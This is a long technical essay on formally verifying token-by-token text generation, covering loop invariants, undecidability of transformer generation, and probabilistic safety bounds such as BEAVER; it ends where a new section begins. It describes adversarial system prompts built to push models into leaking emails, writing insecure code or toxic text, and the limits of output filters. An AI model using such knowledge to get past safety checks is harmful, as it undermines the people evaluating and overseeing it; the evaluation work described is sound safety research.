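# Token-by-token text generation as an unbounded loop: what formal verification can prove about it and what decoding can enforce

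## Text generation as a loop, and what an invariant would prove

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To write an answer, a computer runs the network in a loop. On each pass it picks one piece and adds it to the text, then runs the same network on the longer text, until something makes it stop. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Since the late 1960s, it has had a standard method for loops, which is to find a condition that is true at the start and that every pass preserves. This condition is called an inductive invariant, and a proof based on one holds however long the loop runs.

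Almost no such proofs exist for text generation. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) knows of only a few works on verifying transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. The works cited there concern robustness, which is whether a small change to the input can change the result.

### Tokens, the forward pass and the loop

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, takes as a running example GPT-2-small, an old and small OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One run of the network, a forward pass, turns each token of the input into a list of 768 numbers and sends these lists through 12 layers. In every layer an operation called attention mixes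 in information from earlier positions, and a smaller network then transforms each position separately. From the last position the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token j | context) = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. The lower it is, the more of the probability falls on the highest-scoring token.

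The forward pass ends there, with 50,257 probabilities and no text. Picking the token is the job of a separate procedure, the decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. The chosen token then joins the context, which consists of the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. The vocabulary also contains an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the decoding rule picks it. Put together:

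```
context := prompt
while the last token of context is not end-of-sequence:
    probabilities := forward_pass(context)
    token := decoding_rule(probabilities)
    context := context followed by token
```

These lines do not limit the number of passes. Bollig's notes define a transformer's output letter by letter up to the first end-of-sequence symbol, and if that symbol never appears, the output is undefined. Work that needs a defined output has to add an assumption. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, assumes either that generation ends with probability one or that a maximum length cuts it off.

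In real systems, operators usually set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens for an output. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once (1,024 for GPT-2-small). When a text outgrows the window, a system can drop the oldest tokens and continue. Pakniyat points out that the loop then moves among a finite number of contexts, though there are far too many to list.

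### A small loop, proved correct

To prove something about a loop, one first describes it as a transition system: a set of states, the initial states, and a relation saying which state can follow which. A run is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before. One then marks certain states as bad and asks whether any run can reach them. As Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, set out the method, the answer is no if there is a condition I on states such that:

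1. I holds in every initial state.
2. Whenever I holds in a state, it also holds in every state that can follow.
3. No bad state satisfies I.

The first two requirements make I an inductive invariant, so by induction it holds in every state a run can reach. With the third requirement, this implies that no run can reach a bad state.

Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of two positive integers makes a good example, which Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, work through in a slightly different notation:

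```
r := a;  x := b
while r ≠ x:
    if r > x then r := r - x
    else x := x - r
```

Starting from 18 and 12, the loop moves to 6 and 12, then to 6 and 6, and stops with the correct answer, 6. This tests only one case. For a proof covering all cases, we define the bad states as those in which the loop has stopped (r = x) and r is not the greatest common divisor of a and b. The invariant is that r and x are both positive and gcd(r, x) = gcd(a, b).

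At the start r is a and x is b, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds and r is larger than x. The step replaces r with r − x, which is still positive. Any number that divides both r and x also divides r − x, and any number that divides both r − x and x also divides r, so the greatest common divisor has not changed. The other branch is the same with the names swapped. When the loop stops, r equals x, and the greatest common divisor of a number with itself is that number, so r = gcd(a, b) and the state is not bad. This proof covers every pair of positive integers and any number of steps.

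It does not yet follow that the loop stops. To prove that, verifiers use a separate device called a variant, which is a quantity that is never negative and shrinks with every step. Here the larger of r and x works as a variant. It is a positive integer and each step reduces it, so the loop must eventually stop.

Checking an invariant is often routine, but finding one is hard, and Jacoby and colleagues note that doing so automatically is typically an undecidable problem (a term defined below). One reason is that a condition can be true throughout every run without being inductive, a distinction that *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) draws. For example, if a loop starts with x = 0 and adds 2 each time, the condition "x is not 7" is always true. It still fails the second requirement, because x = 5 satisfies it and the next step gives 7. No run reaches 5, but the requirement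 covers every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. The remedy is to prove the stronger condition "x is even", which each step preserves and which excludes 7.

### Generation in the same form

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a system whose states are all token sequences of any length. At each step, the user or the model adds one token. This is a transition system. Its initial states are the permitted prompts, and a context c can lead to c followed by token w whenever the decoding rule can pick w after c. Under greedy decoding, each context has exactly one successor. Under plain random sampling, it has one for every token in the vocabulary, because softmax never outputs an exact zero, and this alone is enough to make most invariants one might propose fail.

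Suppose the model must never print a certain phone number. The bad states are the contexts that contain the number, and the obvious candidate invariant is "the context does not contain the number". It holds at the start if the prompt is clean, and no bad state satisfies it. The proof then depends on the second requirement, that from every context without the number, including those one digit short of it, the decoding rule never picks the token that completes it. In Euclid's loop, a single fact about division proved the corresponding requirement for all integers. Here the step is a forward pass through millions or billions of learned weights, and the requirement must hold for every clean token sequence, even those no run would produce. The candidate therefore has the same problem as "x is not 7".

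So one would look for a stronger condition, a counterpart of "x is even". Euclid's loop has the same two variables, r and x, at every step, but a generating model's state is its whole context, which grows with each step. A formula about tokens 1 to 500 doesn't cover token 501. One can write conditions on sequences of any length, as the phone number example shows, but to prove that a step preserves one, the proof has to follow it through the network's arithmetic, which involves more quantities each time.

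Perhaps the text is just the wrong choice of state. In practice a computer does not redo all the work for each new token. Within each layer, attention computes two lists of numbers per token: a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on that token, and a value, which is what they draw. Systems store these in a key-value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), this reduces the cost of a step from growing with the square of the sequence length to growing in proportion to it. Pakniyat proves that the cache is a state in the full technical sense. If X_n is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, then

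X_{n+1} = φ(X_n, w) and z = η(X_n, w)

for fixed functions φ and η, and the scores z are exactly those that a fresh pass over the whole text would give. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) likewise takes the accumulated keys and values as the model's hidden state. Generation then looks like a conventional numerical system, with a state and an update rule.

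Unfortunately this state grows too, because each update keeps the old entries and appends new ones. In GPT-2-small, each token adds a key and a value of 768 numbers each in all 12 layers, for a total of 18,432 numbers per token and nearly 19 million with a full window. *Tensor Cache* (2026) reports the same linear growth for an ordinary cache at context lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and a nearly constant size for methods that cap what they keep. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a recurrent network, an older design that carries a memory from step to step, but with a memory of unlimited size. The paper also reports that capping this memory gave scores close to the full model's on four tasks with long inputs, in some cases with an eighth of the cache. But even with similar scores, the capped model can pick different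 tokens from the original, so a proof about one would not apply to the other.

### Unrolling the loop instead

An alternative to finding an invariant is unrolling, which copies out the body of the loop a fixed number of times, k, and checks the resulting loop-free program. If the check succeeds, no run reaches a bad state within k steps. The check doesn't cover any later steps, whereas an invariant covers every step with one argument about a single pass through the loop. However, a violation found by unrolling is a real run that someone can inspect, while a failed invariant may only mean that the condition was too weak.

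Unrolling a recurrent network makes it larger. According to Jacoby and colleagues, a network with n memory units, unrolled for t steps, becomes a network without memory that has (t − 1) · n additional nodes, and in real applications t can run into the hundreds. Checking networks without memory is hard even when they are small.

Generating text by random sampling also introduces branching. GPT-2-small can continue a prompt with about 2.5 billion different two-token sequences. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) unrolls generation into a tree of prefixes, which is feasible because it prunes the tree heavily. One of its two test systems is a small model that plans manufacturing steps with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. By default, the method follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5 percent and stops at a depth of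 20. It also tracks the total probability of the branches it cuts. These limits may well cover nearly everything the model could write for a short manufacturing plan, but they would cover only the first sentence of an essay.

### Safety and liveness

The kind of proof needed depends on the requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs within a finite prefix of the output, and nothing generated later can undo it. For example, "the output never contains this phone number" is a safety property because the output violates it as soon as the last digit appears. Inductive invariants are the tool for proving safety properties.

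A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the output eventually ends". However long the output already is, the next token could be the end-of-sequence token, so no finite prefix proves a violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, formally defines a liveness property as one for which every finite trace has some infinite continuation that satisfies it. A text that has ended can be treated as an infinite trace by adding blanks forever. An invariant alone does not prove that the output ends. As with Euclid's loop, the proof also needs a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot do so forever. Meyer (2025), in *The nature of loops in programming*, links verifiers' habit of proving correctness and termination separately to this same division between safety and liveness. A generating model has no obvious quantity that decreases this way. A token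 budget supplies one artificially, the number of tokens left, but it also changes the property being proved. "The output ends within 500 tokens" is a safety property, since a 501st token would violate it and nothing generated afterward could undo the violation.

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, the output may have to be a complete, valid object in JSON, a common text format for data. Safety requires that the text can always be completed into a valid object, and liveness requires that its last bracket is eventually closed.

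Harm fits less well as a safety property. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as one, so a response that has become harmful remains harmful whatever tokens follow. That seems right for instructions on making a weapon, but wrong for a false medical claim that the next sentence identifies as a myth. Pakniyat distinguishes whether every claim so far has been correct from whether the text ends up correct, and notes that a later correction can make the second true but never the first. Anyone who wants to use an invariant to prove a text harmless has to decide which of these they mean.

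### How hard the question can be

Results on what verification can achieve use a few terms from the theory of computation.

- A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer: a finite set of rules that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and can carry out any algorithm.
- A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The classic case is whether a given program ever halts.
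- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential time for the check, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.
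- EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each of the four classes contains the ones listed before it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Jacoby and colleagues recall that checking a simple network without memory against linear constraints is NP-complete. No known method solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on every input.

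All of these terms describe a problem over its whole range of inputs. Whether an arbitrary program halts is undecidable, but the proof that Euclid's loop halts took only a few lines. An undecidability theorem about transformers therefore rules out a procedure that works for every transformer and every requirement, but a proof about a particular transformer and requirement may still be possible.

Researchers disagree about how much of text generation can be verified. The most pessimistic view is that no general method is possible, because transformers of unrestricted precision and length can simulate any Turing machine. Others compute bounds on the probability that a finite output breaks the rule, instead of seeking a yes-or-no proof. A third group would switch to a model with fixed-size memory, so that an invariant again has a fixed set of variables to describe. A fourth approach leaves the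 network unverified and enforces the invariant during decoding. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) does this for program code by admitting only tokens after which some valid completion still exists.

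## The case that generation cannot be verified in general

The pessimistic view rests on theorems published between 2019 and 2026, which show that the generation loop can carry out any algorithm if it has enough memory. A language model with its prompt is then equivalent to a computer with its program, so Alan Turing's 1936 proof about programs also applies to prompts. No procedure can determine, for every prompt, whether a given event will ever occur during generation. This argument depends on the loop, because a single forward pass has fairly limited computing power.

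### What one pass can compute

GPT-2-small has 12 layers regardless of input length. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Theorists compare such a network to Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a separate circuit for each input length n. Circuits whose depth stays constant and whose gate count grows at most polynomially with n solve the class of problems called AC⁰. Adding gates that take a majority vote among their inputs gives a larger class, TC⁰.

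*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, explains that a transformer that has to answer immediately stays inside these classes. With a constant number of bits per value, it can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of n, the limit is TC⁰. The proofs build a small circuit for each part of each layer and join the circuits. Majority gates appear because attention averages over n positions.

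Many tasks that need a long sequence of steps seem to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another, or tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. This is unproven, since nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

### What the loop adds

Models can write intermediate tokens before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token is added to the context, so the network can use the result of one pass in the next. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer used this way can simulate a Turing machine without using memory outside the network. Their proof uses hard attention, in which a position draws only on the highest-scoring earlier positions. Trained models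 mostly use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all earlier positions. The journal version, *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), also relies on hard attention.

The construction also left out layer normalization, a rescaling step in real transformers, and fed the network the position number i, which a network with that rescaling cannot represent when i is unbounded. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, removed both simplifications, though they kept a form of hard attention and slightly generalized the normalization. In their version, each generated token records one step of the Turing machine: the state it entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved.

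Such a record never shows the whole tape, so the network has to reconstruct the one symbol it needs. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the machine's reading head stands. Then it looks for the most recent step at which the head stood in the same place, and takes the symbol written then. Attention can do the adding, but it computes averages, so at position i the network obtains the head position h only as h/i. Two visits to the same cell therefore produce different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function φ(x, y), which scales the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length one. Because scaling removes any common factor,

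φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1)

for every i. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 exactly when their values of h are equal, and attention can search for that match.

When each token corresponds to one machine step, the length of the chain of thought measures computing power. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the middle two rows of the following table, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for the other rows. In all of these results, the precision can grow with the length of the text.

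| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine solves in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

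Up to this point each Turing machine needed its own transformer, but in practice people give one language model many prompts. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that one fixed transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given a prompt for that function that works on inputs of any length. The prompt is a program in a tiny language with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move a head, write a bit, jump to another instruction depending on the bit under the head, or halt. The transformer's chain of thought records the execution, and a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes at most about t log t tokens. The proof assumes greedy decoding, hard attention and exact arithmetic.

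By August 2026 the theory no longer depended on hard attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention, and precision that grows only logarithmically, can simulate arbitrary Turing machines when the chain of thought has no limit. They also report that a hard-attention decoder can recognize every recursively enumerable language, meaning every set of strings for which some program halts on the members and on nothing else. The decoder has no length fixed in advance and runs until it prints a special acceptance token, which may never happen if the string is not in the set. Verifying that the model will eventually print that token is therefore equivalent to verifying that the string is in the set.

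### A trained model running a universal machine

All of these proofs construct weights by hand. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) instead checked that a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could run a universal Turing machine, which can simulate every other Turing machine, without any change to the model's weights. They used the Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

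A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. Each rule matches the first few symbols of the string and specifies one or more symbols to add. At each step, the system applies the matching rule by appending its output to the end of the string, then deletes the first symbol. A language model works similarly when a program gives it a short window of a long text, appends its output to the end of the text, and moves the window forward by one symbol. Ordinary decoding appends the output directly after the window, so it must be extended to work this way on texts longer than the window.

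The string works as a queue. If every rule just copies the first symbol to the end, the string rotates forever, and each symbol comes past the window again and again. Computation happens by changing symbols as they pass. Suppose a star marks the place where a Turing machine's head stands, and the rules look at two symbols at a time. They copy the first symbol to the end, removing its star if it has one and adding a star if the second symbol has one. Starting from a, b, c, d with the star on c, three steps give:

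```
a  b  c* d
b  c* d  a
c* d  a  b*
d  a  b* c
```

The star has moved one place to the left, from c to b. Moving it to the right is much harder because a rule can change only the first symbol of the window, and by the time d reaches the front, c has gone to the back. The construction therefore sends several markers around the ring at different speeds until one reaches the right-hand neighbor. On a string of n symbols, a complete machine step to the left takes 2n steps of the Lag system, and a step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For n = 100, a step to the left takes 200 Lag-system steps and a step to the right takes 980,400.

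The machine they simulated has 15 states and two tape symbols and is one of the smallest known universal machines. Each symbol of the Lag system combines a tape symbol, a machine state (or a blank) and a marker, which gives 262 combinations and 2,027 rules. Of these rules, 2,011 append one symbol. The other 16 append two, and the simulation uses them to add a cell when the head reaches the end of the tape.

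The undecidability result depends entirely on those 16 rules. Without them, each step would delete one symbol and add one, so the string would never change length. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system is weaker than a Turing machine. It can reach only finitely many strings from any given input, so one can decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a string.

To run the rules on Gemini, the authors represented each of the 262 symbols by a pair of tokens and wrote a system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, that contained the full rule set. Each call gave the model this prompt followed by two symbols, and the model had to reply with the one or two symbols that the matching rule prescribes. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds to make the replies deterministic. After some experimentation, they found a prompt that made the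 model reply correctly in all 2,027 cases.

A check of 2,027 short calls is enough to cover runs of any length because no call contains more than the system prompt and two symbols. If the model's string matches the Lag system's string at one step, and the model applies the next rule correctly, the strings also match at the next step. By induction, they match at every step. The proof requires the model to always give identical replies to identical calls, since one wrong reply in a run of millions of calls could make the simulation fail.

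Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the exercise with a smaller system of 1,857 rules on a version of Meta's Llama 4. An automated search found the system prompt by trying variants and using feedback on which rules the model got wrong. The model's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the check on exactly the same model.

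### From halting to generation

Suppose an algorithm D could always correctly decide, given a prompt and a token, whether greedy generation from that prompt will ever produce that token. The construction of Qiu and colleagues lets us mechanically translate any program M into a prompt and add any input x to it. Their transformer then writes out the run of M on x, producing a stop token if M halts and generating forever if it doesn't. Running D on this prompt and the stop token would therefore determine whether M halts on x. Since M and x are arbitrary, D would solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

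The same argument works for the prompted Gemini system. The universal machine halts only when it reads a 1 in state J, so the question becomes whether the token pair for that symbol ever appears. The choice of event matters little. For example, replacing M with a program that runs M and then outputs a certain phone number shows that no algorithm can decide whether a model's answer will contain that number.

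Rice's theorem generalizes this trick to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have such a property. Suppose some program P has the property and a program that never halts lacks it. From M and x, we can build a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then behaves like P. If M halts on x, the new program computes the same thing as P and has the property. If M does not halt, the new program never halts either, so it lacks the property. A procedure for testing the property would thus solve the halting problem. (If the program that never halts has the property, the same argument applies to the property's opposite.) With a universal transformer, prompts are programs, so no algorithm can decide for all prompts whether they have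 properties such as "gives an even number for every input" or "never returns this phone number".

If a prompt leads to the forbidden token, running the model long enough will show it. Prompts that never lead to it are harder, and they are the ones a verifier must prove harmless. Suppose each of them had an inductive invariant that a computer could check in some fixed logic. One could then alternate between running the generation and checking all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually either the token or a valid proof would turn up. This would again decide halting, which is impossible. So for any fixed proof system that is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, there are harmless prompts that it cannot prove harmless. This is the strongest conclusion the argument supports, and it holds however clever the verifier is.

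This conclusion applies to all prompts taken together, not to any single prompt that someone would want to use. It also assumes greedy decoding and no limit on the length of a run. The theorems require memory that a deployed system, with its finite window and fixed precision, may not have. Under plain random sampling, any token can appear at any step, so the useful question is how likely a token is to appear, not whether it ever can.

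### Do trained models ever compute like this?

One objection is that a theorem about the existence of weights does not show that training will find them. For example, the library in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) takes the description of a Turing machine and writes the corresponding weights directly into a transformer, without training. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their own constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well.

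Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this caution in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They ask whether a model that has learned from chains of thought up to a certain length will continue correctly on longer ones. Their idealized learner picks a simple transformer that fits all the shorter examples. With a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, the resulting model can be relied on to continue correctly only for problems in TC⁰, the class to which a single pass was already confined. The obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the last value written in a given place. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation depends on the second operation.

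The same theory predicts that transformers can get around the barrier and learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length if every tape cell has its own "signpost" token, so that the vocabulary grows with the problem, and the chain of thought records changes of value instead of values alone. In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, transformers trained from scratch failed to extend their reasoning to longer cases on three tasks: checking whether a string has an even number of ones, evaluating Boolean formulas and tracking permutations. Adding signposts and recording changes of value improved the results.

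This weakens the pessimistic argument about ordinary chain of thought, but it does not affect the Lag-system experiments. In those experiments, every call has nearly the same length, so the model never has to process a text longer than it has seen. The rules are in the prompt, and a simple outer program stores the long string. It remains open whether a trained model would be as reliable when it reads its own growing context, as in normal use. The checks on Gemini and Llama do not cover that case.

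Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that universality does not depend on training. They froze the weights of random, untrained networks and trained an encoder and a decoder, which translate the symbols of the Lag system into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. They found translations that made the random networks apply all 1,857 rules correctly, provided the networks were above a minimum size, which varied with the architecture. The translation probably accounts for part of this success, because it was trained on exactly the rules it had to reproduce.

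In any case, the objection does little to help a verifier. A model that imitates a Turing machine badly will, after a thousand steps, print something other than the correct run, and a safety proof has to cover whatever it prints. Showing that a model is not Turing complete does not by itself provide a decision procedure, let alone an invariant.

### Undecidable programs with easy proofs

The other, stronger objection is that halting and all the properties covered by Rice's theorem are also undecidable for ordinary programs, because every general-purpose programming language is Turing-complete. People still use invariants to verify such programs, including Euclid's loop.

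No method can accept every program, always finish and always give the right answer, so practical verifiers drop one of these requirements. They may accept only a restricted class of programs, return "don't know" when they fail to find a proof, or check an invariant that a person supplies. A verifier for text generation could do the same. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) reaches a similar position on filters that inspect finished outputs. It shows that some policies are undecidable and have no perfect filter, while others, such as a ban on a regular set of phrasings, can have one. The paper also stresses that its theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate, so a filter for an undecidable policy may still be accurate in ordinary use.

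The Gemini experiment supports the pessimists' premise but undermines their conclusion. Its proof establishes an inductive invariant, "the string equals the Lag system's string", for an unbounded loop around a large trained model. Proofs about ordinary programs then carry over to that loop. For example, if the universal machine's tape holds Euclid's method and the numbers 18 and 12, the shrinking-variant argument shows that Gemini's loop will halt with 6 on the tape, though only after a very large number of calls.

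The design of the loop made the proof possible. Each call was restricted to two symbols, so the number of cases was finite, and the model was told exactly what to do in each of them. Similarly, programmers who intend to verify their code choose a loop whose invariant they can state, and they rewrite the loop if the proof fails. Nobody chose the weights of a language model with an invariant in mind, and in normal use each step depends on the entire context. That difference explains the shortage of proofs about text generation better than undecidability does, because undecidability applies just as much to the software that people have verified.

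## The case for bounding probabilities instead of proving invariants

Plain random sampling can pick any token at any step, so the claim that a model never prints a certain text is usually false. Several groups of researchers therefore compute the probability that a finite answer breaks a rule, given one fixed prompt or a distribution of prompts. A developer can use this probability when deciding whether to release a model, since a prompt that leads to insecure code half the time is a more serious problem than one that does so once in a billion answers.

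The change also removes the need to reason about the network's arithmetic over every possible context. With the prompt fixed, a verifier can run the network on continuations of that prompt and read the probabilities from its output.

### How BEAVER computes its bounds

The most developed tool of this kind is the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues present in *BEAVER*. It bounds P, the total probability of all complete responses that satisfy a rule:

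P = Σ μ(s), summed over every complete response s that satisfies the rule

Here μ(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s. A separate program, the oracle, checks whether a response satisfies the rule. It can be a word list, a code scanner or a trained classifier, as long as it always returns the same result for the same response.

BEAVER records its search in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token per branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model begins its response that way. The leaves of the tree make up the frontier. Some leaves are complete responses that satisfy the rule, some are complete responses that violate it, and the rest are unresolved. The bounds come straight from these leaves:

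lower bound = total probability of the satisfying leaves

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves

At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle classifies it without a forward pass. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a branch for each possible next token.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "ha", "damn" and an end token, and the rule forbids "damn". Later tokens can't remove the word, so BEAVER can immediately count any prefix containing it as a violation. The first forward pass gives "ha" a probability of 0.7, "damn" 0.1 and the end token 0.2. The most probable unresolved leaf is now "ha". A second pass, on the prompt followed by "ha", gives "ha" 0.1, "damn" 0.2 and the end token 0.7, and BEAVER multiplies each by 0.7.

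| Forward passes | New satisfying leaf | New violating leaf | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | everything, 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | empty response, 0.20 | "damn", 0.10 | "ha", 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 2 | "ha" and end, 0.49 | "ha damn", 0.14 | "ha ha", 0.07 | 0.69 to 0.76 |

The remaining 0.07 is the total probability of the infinitely many responses, of every length, that begin with "ha ha". BEAVER has checked none of them, but P must still be between 0.69 and 0.76.

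The bounds are sound after every step because each complete response is already a leaf or extends exactly one unresolved leaf. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children, which changes neither bound. Classifying a complete response either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound by that response's probability. The interval can therefore only shrink, and P stays inside it. This makes "P lies between the bounds" an inductive invariant of the verifier's loop, not of the model's generation loop.

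This argument works for any order of expansion; the order affects only the number of forward passes. A user sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER finishes when it has resolved every sequence with a probability above ε. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so by always expanding the most probable leaf, BEAVER expands every incomplete sequence above ε and no others. Any other verifier that expands one sequence per forward pass must expand all of these too, which is how Wadhwa and colleagues prove that none reaches the tolerance in fewer passes. A search in a different order might still reach the verdict sooner, because the theorem covers only the tolerance.

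Current models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, too many to store at every branch. In the experiments, BEAVER kept at most 500 tokens per expansion, or fewer if a smaller set covered 99 percent of the probability. It added the discarded probability to the upper bound, so the interval was wider but still sound.

### Verdicts on five open models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

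- In the privacy task, the model completes a list of names and email addresses. A response violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.
- In the secure code task, the model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A detector based on code patterns judges the result.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence. The rule is broken if a classifier called Detoxify gives the response, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

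For each task they drew 300 prompts, each combining a request with a system prompt written to push the model toward a violation. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on P was below 0.9, meaning that more than 10 percent of responses break the rule, and safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9. The table adds up the verdicts for all five models, so each task has 1,500.

| Task | Maximum length | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Risky verdicts compared with a sampling verifier |
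|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | about equal |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many |

BEAVER left nearly half the secure-code cases undecided. On toxicity, 216 of the 218 "safe" verdicts were for the two Qwen3 models. BEAVER rated Gemma-3-12B risky on 281 of its 300 toxicity prompts, and Qwen3-4B on 54. A "safe" verdict still allows a model to break the rule in one response out of ten.

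The figure of 7.6 reflects BEAVER's advantage over sampling that must give bounds that are certain to hold, which is not how evaluators normally use sampling. The rival verifier samples whole responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating total. A repeated response adds nothing, and when a toxic sentence has thousands of possible wordings, each one adds very little. People who evaluate models by sampling usually just count violations. The 2,500 forward passes allowed are enough for 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if 50 of those were toxic, any standard confidence interval would put the violation rate far above 10 percent. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, such an interval has a small chance of being wrong.

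BEAVER also used about a quarter as many forward passes as the sampler on toxicity and a thirteenth as many on privacy, where the sampler kept drawing the same few addresses. BEAVER took about two minutes to verify each prompt on secure code and on toxicity.

Wadhwa and colleagues generalize from single prompts to a distribution by treating the 300 prompts as random draws and applying the Clopper-Pearson method, which turns a count of successes into an interval for the underlying rate. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. The true share can be higher because undecided prompts count as not risky. The verdicts on the sampled prompts are certain, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from generalizing to the rest of the distribution.

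### Searching for rare harms

A tolerance of 0.001, which BEAVER used for code and toxicity, is too coarse for harms that occur once in a million answers. Nazeri and colleagues address these rarer harms in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They search the same kind of tree but prioritize prefixes that look likely to turn harmful. To identify these prefixes, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt and compute the average difference between the network's internal activations on the two sets. The search favors fairly probable prefixes whose activations point in the harmful direction.

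Each harmful answer found this way adds its exact probability to a running total, which is a lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound is sound even if the direction guides the search poorly, because that only makes the search miss harmful answers.

With about 1,000 generated tokens per run, ordinary sampling estimated the probability of harm at zero in all the reported experiments. The 95 percent confidence intervals started at zero and had upper limits between 4 and 28 percent. The directed search proved nonzero lower bounds in most of the same settings, for example 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3.2 3B on one prompt and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Microsoft's Phi-4 on another. These bounds show that harmful output is possible, but the true probability could be many times higher because the search doesn't limit the total probability of the harmful outputs it missed. A lower bound can show that a prompt is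 unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 secure code and 50 toxicity prompts for each of two models, with the same budget per prompt. A prompt counted as risky if more than 10 percent of responses to it would break a rule. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four cases, with the largest difference on toxicity for Gemma-3-12B, at 47 against 20. But the 10 percent threshold suits BEAVER and excludes the rare harms that Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find.

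### Model checking a truncated tree

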